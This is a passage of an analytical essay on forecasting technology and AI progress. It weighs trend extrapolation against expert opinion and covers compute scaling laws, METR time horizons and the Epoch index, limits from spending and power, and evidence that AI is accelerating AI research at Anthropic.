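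They used the complete records to decide which technologies were improving, but a forecaster partway through the period would not have had those records. One of the 13 technologies they dropped was nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. Expert forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. The error figures therefore apply to technologies already known to keep improving over the whole period, which a forecaster can't be sure of in advance.

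The 53 records include several lasting changes of slope, which raised the measured errors, but Farmer and Lafond concluded that such breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting hopeless. They expected solar modules, which cost 82 cents a watt in 2013, to keep getting about 10% cheaper each year, and gave a probability of about 5% that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. By 2024 modules sold for roughly 10 to 15 cents a watt on the world market, below the central forecast of about 27 cents but still inside their 95% range.

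### Trends against expert opinion

Hindcasts show how well a formula would have worked if someone had used it consistently. Measuring how well real forecasters did requires collecting published forecasts and checking each one. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues did this in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013) and compared nine attributes of the forecasts. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and accuracy was higher over short horizons than long ones.

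The project checked 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Carie Mullins, one of the team, extended the set to 1,055 in 2012 and again found numerical trends the most accurate. New Space Economy also reports that the events experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, but that quantitative methods were better at predicting when.

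Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but they could not explain why from their data. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) suggests a reason. Albright reviewed a hundred innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. Fewer than half had arrived in time, but about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, which Albright credited to sustained trends in those fields. Kahn and Wiener had relied on judgement rather than fitted curves, so a steady trend seems to help expert judgement as well as curve-fitting.

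*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined forecasts of ten years or more on population, energy and the economy as well as technology. They came from 16 documents, including the 1972 report *Limits to Growth* and a NASA forecast of space technology. The statistical analysis covered 423 forecasts. Those based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, whether or not the forecaster had put numbers on the trend. Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead were no less accurate than forecasts for ten.

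That last result seems to contradict Farmer and Lafond, but the scoring may explain it. Mullins generally counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time span, unless the forecaster had given a range. A ten-year forecast could be off by three years and still count, and a thirty-year forecast could be off by nine. In Farmer and Lafond's basic formula, the typical error divided by the horizon τ is proportional to √(1/τ + 1/m), which shrinks as the horizon grows. The error in years can therefore grow with the horizon while forecasts pass Mullins's test just as often.

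In *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that commissioned Mullins's study, advised against drawing major conclusions from it, partly because the study treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. Open Philanthropy also rejected the random guesses that both Mullins and Fye's team used as a benchmark. If forecasters use trends mostly for easy questions, trends will look like the better method even when they are not. World population, for instance, has a long record and changes slowly, while machine intelligence has no comparable record. A fair comparison would need experts and trend forecasters to answer the same questions.

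The researchers also had to leave out vague forecasts, and predictions of general AI are often vague. One forecast from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Open Philanthropy points out that it is unclear whether a machine that only did well on IQ tests would count. The results on method also come from one group of researchers, since Mullins co-wrote the 2013 paper and led both later studies. These results are some evidence that extending trends predicts measurable technologies better than opinion does, but very little evidence about general AI.

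### Dated predictions of AI

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied predictions of general AI directly in their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They were the first to analyse the collection that Armstrong and colleagues returned to in 2014. They recorded the date each person gave, whatever the reasoning behind it, so their results mainly concern opinion and do not test extrapolation. They could not measure how accurate the dates were because human-level AI did not yet exist. They could show that the predictions contradicted one another, with dates decades apart, so most must be badly wrong. They could also show that the predictions still open looked much like those that had already failed.

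Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predicted dates were indistinguishable from everyone else's, was a mistake. Katja Grace reported in 2016 that it came from misreading a spreadsheet column, which seemed to record whether each person was an expert but actually recorded how the person had arrived at the date. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The comparison between experts and non-experts in the 2014 paper is therefore also unreliable, but the clustering of dates 15 to 25 years ahead does not depend on it.

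### Whether AI keeps pace with hardware

Hans Moravec's forecasts in the 1980s used price trends. In his 1998 paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he also argued that AI improves at the same pace as the computers available to researchers, and he predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's computing power in the 2020s.

Farmer and Lafond's method gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty in his hardware date. He had about 90 years of data on the cost of computing and was forecasting about 25 years ahead, so the bracketed term in their formula is about 32. If computing prices were as erratic as transistor prices, for which σ is 0.24, the typical error is a factor of about four, or just under three years of progress at the transistor's pace. A tenfold change in the estimate of the brain's computing power would move the date by more than that.

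Moravec's claim that AI keeps pace with hardware is a separate hypothesis, and price statistics can't test it. Farmer and Lafond could combine 53 technologies because each had a cost per unit. Even so, they called finding units that keep the same meaning a "ubiquitous problem", since a modern television, for example, is far better than an early one. Testing Moravec's claim the same way would require yearly scores for general machine ability, alongside the computing power researchers used, and nobody had such scores.

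Moravec used chess as evidence, since chess programs had become stronger as computers became faster. He put the speed of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, at the equivalent of three trillion operations a second on an ordinary computer, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. But chess programs search through possible moves, so a faster computer lets them look further ahead, whereas DARPA's expert systems had gained very little from extra speed. Moravec's forecast depended on AI keeping pace with hardware even when it used methods that nobody had yet invented.

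In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Grace examined several areas, including chess, where researchers did have scores. She found that gains from better algorithms were between 50% and 100% as large as gains from better hardware. A forecaster who counted only hardware would therefore have missed between a third and a half of the total improvement. This supports Moravec's view that abilities can improve steadily, but it also means that the price of computing is an incomplete indicator. Because success could be measured in these areas, the results are weak evidence about how general intelligence would improve.

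The assumption that AI keeps pace with hardware can change the forecast far more than uncertainty in hardware prices does. For example, a 1998 forecast that made this assumption might put a goal 27 years away, in 2025. If AI improved only half as fast as hardware, the date would move to 2052.

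## Extending the trends of deep learning, 2018 to 2026

Moravec's claim that AI keeps pace with its computers became easier to examine in the 2010s, when researchers turned to deep learning. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. The same basic method kept improving as companies used more computing power, so forecasters could plot how much computing power each system had used and how well it performed.

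### Compute and error

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list this among the most significant trend extrapolations in AI, but the rate was too high to extend for long. Over five years it implies growth of about 200,000-fold. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, found in 2024 that the training compute of leading models had grown four to five times a year since 2010, which is only 1,000-fold to 3,000-fold over five years. Amodei and Hernandez's data began when researchers trained on one or two graphics processors, so their trend included a huge one-time gain from moving to large clusters.

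For language models, a rule of thumb gives the training compute C:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so training it took about 3.2 × 10^23 operations. Companies now rarely publish N or D, so Epoch often estimates the operations from the number of chips and the length of the training run. It estimates about 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is 25-fold growth in 28 months, or a doubling every six months.

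Solomonoff and Moravec had only a guess to connect computing power with ability. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found something better in 2020. They trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, the average surprise at the next token, which is lower for a model that predicts text well. Loss fell along a smooth curve as compute grew:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

This kind of relation is called a scaling law. Increasing compute tenfold reduces loss by about 11%. Halving the loss takes roughly a million times the compute (2^20), or ten years of growth at fourfold a year.

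Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the law in 2022 after training more than 400 models. They added a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable, and separate terms for model size and data:

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

E is the floor, and A and B are constants fitted to the results. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" concluded that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used. Its 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same training compute. A forecaster who had extended the 2020 curve would have missed this gain, since it came from using the same compute to train a smaller model on more text.

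OpenAI used a scaling law to predict GPT-4's final loss in advance. According to its 2023 technical report, the prediction was accurate, although it was based on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The company also predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems. But on a test called hindsight neglect, which asks whether a bet was wise given what the person knew at the time, earlier models had done worse as they grew, while GPT-4 did very well. Loss is therefore easier to forecast than particular abilities.

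According to thezvi in *AI #196*, in November 2026 OpenAI published the improvement over time in its models' perplexity (another way of expressing loss) and proposed it as a measure for pacing AI development.

### Two indicators of ability

Scores on ordinary tests are hard to extrapolate far ahead. Sarma and colleagues, whose review was mostly drafted by language models, write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. Forecasters also can't extrapolate scores on tests that haven't been written, and *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that benchmarks hard enough to challenge the AI systems of 2035 don't exist yet.

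Epoch gets around this by combining many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model a capability c, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a steepness a, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

Epoch then chooses all these numbers together to fit the known scores as closely as possible. The models don't all have to take the same tests, provided the sets of tests they take overlap enough. Epoch can put GPT-4 and a model from 2026 on one scale even if GPT-4 scores near zero on the hard tests and the newer model scores near 100% on the easy ones, because models in between have taken both.

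Epoch set the index's scale arbitrarily, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so a score of 160 doesn't mean a model is twice as capable as one with 80. By Epoch's figures, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken the top places by the time of Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

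METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that anyone can understand. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

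log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log2(t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time, and α and β are numbers fitted for each AI model. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, and an AI model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task in much less than two hours.

METR's estimates rise from about four minutes for GPT-4 to roughly 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The journalist Timothy B. Lee had written in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's chart, which he called the most famous in AI, might soon be obsolete.

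METR's newest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

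### Which years count as recent

A forecaster who extends recent trends has to decide when "recent" begins. METR (2026) published three doubling times for the 50% time horizon in January 2026, which differ mainly in the years they cover. The table extends each trend from February 2026, when Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours. Reaching a working month (167 hours) from there takes 3.8 doublings, and reaching a working year (2,000 hours) takes 7.4.

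| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |

AI systems would be able to do month-long tasks in about two years at the slowest rate of progress and eleven months at the fastest, if both estimates start from the same latest measurement.

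A longer record usually gives a better estimate of the average rate, as Farmer and Lafond's formula shows. But the early part of this record consists of only three models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and METR never ran them on the enlarged set of tasks it introduced in January 2026. Estimates from the short record can change a lot when the tasks change. When METR went from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

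Some of the fast growth may also come from a range of task lengths where longer tasks are barely harder for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data without assuming that tasks get harder for AI at a steady rate as they get longer for people, and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, so the trend since 2024 begins within this range.

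This can't be the whole explanation, because the horizon kept growing quickly after the easy stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached 60 minutes in February 2025, and the horizon grew twelvefold over the next year, doubling about every 97 days.

There is also a case for expecting the fast period to end. Developers had recently begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a large share of computing budgets and can't keep growing faster than the rest. The move to large clusters after 2012 also sped up growth temporarily.

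The Epoch index provides a partial check. Epoch found that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and that the pace has since held at 14 or 15 points a year. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon at 80% success. At that pace, the rule implies a doubling about every four months, close to METR's rate since 2023.

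Anthropic may be moving faster. METR examined the company's internal data between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's data included three internal models better than any the public had seen, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. But METR cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Naam attributes much of the gain in Anthropic's public models to catching up with competitors. That fits the steady pace of the Epoch index, which tracks the best model from any company.

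On this evidence, four months is the most defensible single doubling time for 2026. At that rate, the trend would reach month-long tasks in the middle of 2027. Giving only that date would hide an uncertainty of about half a year either way, which comes just from the choice of years used to estimate the trend.

### A forecast published in advance

METR's trend is old enough to test. In March 2025 Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model they had measured was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, and METR's later figure for it is 60 minutes. Opus 4.6 came out just under a year after it, which allows for about 1.7 doublings, so the forecast for February 2026 is

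60 minutes × 2^1.7 ≈ 3.2 hours

METR measured about 12 hours, nearly four times as much. At the seven-month rate, AI would have needed until March 2027 to get there.

Both measurements are uncertain. The 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes, so the forecast ranges from 1.7 to 5.7 hours. METR first put Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours, then found a mistake in its curve-fitting and lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. If the interval shrank in proportion, its lower end is about 5 hours, and the two ranges barely overlap. Even that overlap probably overstates how well the forecast fits, because many of the same tasks went into both estimates, and an error in the human times would tend to push both in the same direction.

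METR's change of tasks doesn't explain the low forecast either. On its original 170 tasks, METR estimated time horizons of 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which appeared nine months later. The seven-month trend predicts 137 minutes, less than half the estimate for Opus 4.5, though that estimate's interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes was wide enough to include the forecast. With the new tasks, the interval narrowed to 170 to 729 minutes, and the corresponding forecast of 146 minutes fell just below it.

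Kwa and colleagues had noticed that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR put the possible faster rate at one doubling every four months, which would have predicted about 7 hours for February 2026, too low by a factor of less than two. Extending the trend worked reasonably well from the recent years but badly from the full record. A forecaster would have learned the opposite from the compute trend of 2018.

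People who tried to make better forecasts than the trend erred in both directions. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen good arguments that a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than usual but without very large jumps. A METR researcher published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January, and by February, in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, she thought those for software engineering were much too conservative.

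### How the expert panels did

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked a large panel of specialists and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on earlier prediction questions) for their own judgement. Some of the questions had been resolved by 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%, and their median dates for it had been 2035 and 2030 respectively.

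Superforecasters and specialists had both expected much slower progress across four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

Both forecasts were too slow, the panel's by five to ten years on the Olympiad and METR's seven-month trend by about one year on its own tasks. The trend's smaller error is not clear evidence that extending trends works better than relying on opinion, because the panel and METR answered different questions, and the Olympiad had no long series of scores that a forecaster could have extended in 2022.

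The institute started a new series of surveys in 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In spring 2026 it asked experts and superforecasters when artificial general intelligence would arrive, assuming that it comes before 2100. The survey defined this as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The forecast dates are decades away, but the institute has already said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

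The wording of a survey question can change a forecast more than several years of evidence. Sarma and colleagues describe a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires companies to adopt the machines, but it is hard to believe that adoption would take another 69 years. Extending a trend gives the same result however someone phrases the question, although the forecaster still has to explain what the result means.

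### What a longer time horizon means

Gregory Lewis (2026) doubts that any of these curves can show how fast AI is improving. He argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has evenly spaced units like those on a thermometer. A small rise in a benchmark score might mean a huge gain in usefulness, or almost none. If he is right, the scores can rank models but can't show that progress is exponential.

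Nguyen and Fithian's easy stretch is a good example of what worries Lewis. Still, forecasting when AI will complete month-long software tasks doesn't require a true scale of intelligence, because the time horizon is already in the right units. His criticism applies fully only when someone converts the horizon into a claim about human-level machine intelligence.

However, the human task times behind these units are uncertain. METR reports that only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and that it measured human times for just five of those and estimated the other 26. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction,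 by as much as people's times typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 up or down.

A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the four-month rate, so it affects a forecast date less than the choice of years does. A bias that grows with task length would be more serious. If METR happened to give the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the doubling time would be wrong. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

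Many readers are also surprised that METR's main figure is based on a 50% success rate, which an employer would rarely accept from a person. METR also publishes a time horizon at 80%, which was about four hours for Mythos Preview, compared with at least 16 hours at 50%. The two horizons have followed similar trends. If they stay parallel, a fourfold difference means AI would reach any given task length at 80% reliability two doublings, or about eight months, later than at 50%.

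Near-perfect reliability is much further away. If METR's fitted curve holds at a 99% success rate, Mythos Preview would reach that rate only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Checking can make up for some unreliability. A program that fails half the time is useful if a failed attempt wastes little time or money and is easy to spot, but it is a liability if a person has to spend hours finding the mistake.

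METR's tasks have clear instructions and a computer can score them, whereas real work often relies on conversations, habits and project knowledge that nobody has written down. When METR announced the trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it said that the best models could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as assisting an executive remotely. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people share the chart as a sign that AI will soon replace a large proportion of office workers, which is far more than software tests can establish.

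Evidence from late 2026 supports the objection. Hong tried six models, including the top two on Epoch's index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

These results show that AI's level on real work is lower than the benchmarks suggest, but a forecaster also needs to know how fast it is rising. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential growth at very different levels, though much of the data was weaker than for software. If real work follows the same pattern, AI's performance on it lags behind the benchmarks but is improving at a similar rate.

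Naam disputes that the lines are parallel. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI tasks inside their companies. After adjusting in the models' favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he calculates that AI models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizon implied by the Epoch index is 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

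Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled professionals who are new to the task. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster, which would reduce the 33-fold gap at OpenAI to about threefold. Even the full gap is only five doublings, a delay of 20 months at one doubling every four months.

The delay would be much longer if the horizon on real work also doubles more slowly, as Naam believes. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have on an extension of METR's chart. Four months is a very short record, and the tasks that researchers hand to AI may change as the models improve. But if the internal horizon doubled only once a year, it would take more than nine years to grow from 16 minutes to a working month.

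## What could change the pace without a national programme

AI companies pay for most of the growth in training compute, so the trend depends on how much they can spend and how quickly their researchers find better methods. Both can change without government action. Shortages of money, power or chips would slow the trend, and AI that speeds up AI research would accelerate it.

### Why spending has to slow

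Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year and that a dollar buys a third more computing each year. Spending then has to triple every year, because 3 × 4/3 = 4. A company that spends $10 billion in 2026 would need to spend $810 billion in 2030 and about $22 trillion in 2033, more than two thirds of what the US economy now produces in a year. Long before then, the company will have to increase its training compute more slowly.

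How much this would slow AI depends on how closely ability follows compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that a model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and that researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. Under these assumptions, slower growth in compute slows the growth of both training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

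The table applies their rule to the four-month doubling time, starting from the 12-hour horizon of February 2026. It assumes that spending keeps tripling until February 2027 and then changes.

| Spending after February 2027 | Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time of the horizon | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps tripling | 4-fold | 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
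| Grows 1.5-fold a year | 2-fold | 8 months | August 2027 | January 2030 |
| Stays level | 1.33-fold | 19 months | May 2028 | Early 2034 |

A slowdown hardly affects goals that are already close, but it can delay distant ones by years. Whitfill and colleagues found the same pattern using OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute grows at roughly the old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Compared with the plain trend, the projected date for month-long tasks at 50% success moved from 2029 to 2033, and the date for 80% success was seven years later.

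Their evidence for the rule is limited. They compared small and large versions of two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that the time horizon rose fairly steadily with compute, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They also assumed that research labour, human or artificial, never limits progress. The time horizon has since grown faster than the seven-month trend they used, without a matching rise in the growth of compute, so the rule can't fully explain the horizon's growth.

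### Power, chips, data and money

Epoch AI estimated in August 2024 that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. Electric power was the tightest limit it considered, followed by chip supply. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and three companies make almost all of it. In a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch again expected that growth could continue until 2030, although the largest clusters would cost more than $100 billion and use gigawatts of power.

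If compute grows fourfold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations in July 2025, it will reach Epoch's limit in late 2029. Epoch's analysis therefore supports extending the compute trend for about three more years, but not much further.

A feasible training run also needs funding and a site. OpenAI already projects slower growth before 2030. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They also cite some researchers who think most improvements in algorithms are really improvements in training data, which could run short, and others who find that new algorithms mostly let developers get more out of the data they have.

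Money looked less scarce in 2026 because AI companies' revenue was rising faster than their spending needed to. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when he wrote in 2026. But revenue can't grow eightfold a year for long, and Cunningham and colleagues note that the companies pay for most of their spending with investors' money. If investors lose confidence, spending could slow well before revenue does.

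The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, even if companies can still buy more computers. He thinks much of the recent improvement came from methods that were cheap only at first. Reinforcement learning used a tiny part of training budgets in 2024, so developers could expand it many times over before the cost mattered. They also let models run for longer on each question, which makes every answer more expensive. Ord worked out from OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model that a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning helped only about as much as a tenfold increase in running time per question.

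Those charts describe one early model, and developers may have found more efficient ways to train since. Growth in Epoch's capabilities index had not slowed by September 2026. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data, METR saw no evidence that a major shortage of compute, data or better algorithms would hold the company back in the next 12 months. But Infobae reports that METR changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the review and was not confident in this conclusion. Ord's argument is plausible, and he expects the slowdown to begin in 2027, so the 2026 figures are only weak evidence against it.

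### When AI speeds up AI research

Better AI can help researchers find better algorithms, which produce still better AI. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI, though some use the term only when machines do all the research. Solomonoff's "infinity point" depended on the same feedback. The feedback doesn't guarantee acceleration, because each discovery may make the next one harder to find.

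Cunningham and colleagues write A for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a model of a given ability needs half as much training compute. By their figures, the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. In a simple version of their model, the speed of improvement depends on A itself:

dA/dt = k · A^ε

Here k is a constant and ε is the combined strength of all the feedback. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, k · A^(ε−1). Growth stays exponential only if ε is exactly 1. Each time A quadruples, the growth rate doubles if ε is 1.5 and halves if ε is 0.5.

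These results assume that the number of researchers and computers stays fixed. But companies have kept adding both, which can keep growth exponential even when ε is below 1. Decades of steady progress therefore don't mean that AI research could sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the feedback is strong enough by multiplying three quantities. The first is the growth rate of efficiency relative to that of research effort, which they put at about 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. The second is how much capability rises with efficiency. Using Epoch's data, they estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the capabilities index. The third is how much research effort rises with each extra point. Acceleration sustains itself only if doubling efficiency produces models that at least double research effort, which requires a rise of about 15% per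 point.

They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in early 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later said that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, research would have had to become almost 12 times as productive over the same 16 points.

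Different estimates of the inputs can reverse this result. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still triples, the threshold drops to about 7% per point, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, partly because making an engineer faster doesn't supply more computers for experiments. Technical workers in a wider survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors called the calculation "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

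The feedback can also be strong for a while and then weaken. Suppose training involves two steps that cost the same, and AI cuts the cost of one by 90%. The total cost falls by 45%, but further improvements to that step can never bring the total saving above 50%. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help with an apple harvest, because so far the agents have been finding the low-hanging fruit of research.

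### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic has published more than any other company about how it uses AI in its own research. Its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reported that Claude had written over 80% of the company's merged code in May. In September Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work. The amount of code is also a poor measure of research progress, since a company can produce far more code without having more good ideas.

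Anthropic's survey figures have similar problems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and thought its staff survey was of little use as evidence about risk, because of the small sample, the wording of the questions and how hard it is for people to judge how much AI helps them. In October, staff using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence too, since the answers came from informal polls and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

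Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that meeting the threshold requires the company to observe or expect this pace, and AI to be a plausible cause. As of September, Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling of the pace, but its published estimates had risen from at least 1.5 times the old pace in the Claude Opus 5.5 report to 1.7 times in the Haiku 5.5 report.

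METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's AI R&D was progressing at about twice its old pace, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted, as 80,000 Hours reports. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If so, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

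Outsiders can't check this properly. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The company's index also measures tasks that a computer can easily score, and AI may improve more at these than at choosing what to study. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

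On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet it. The announcement to investors is partly a forecast. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based it on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

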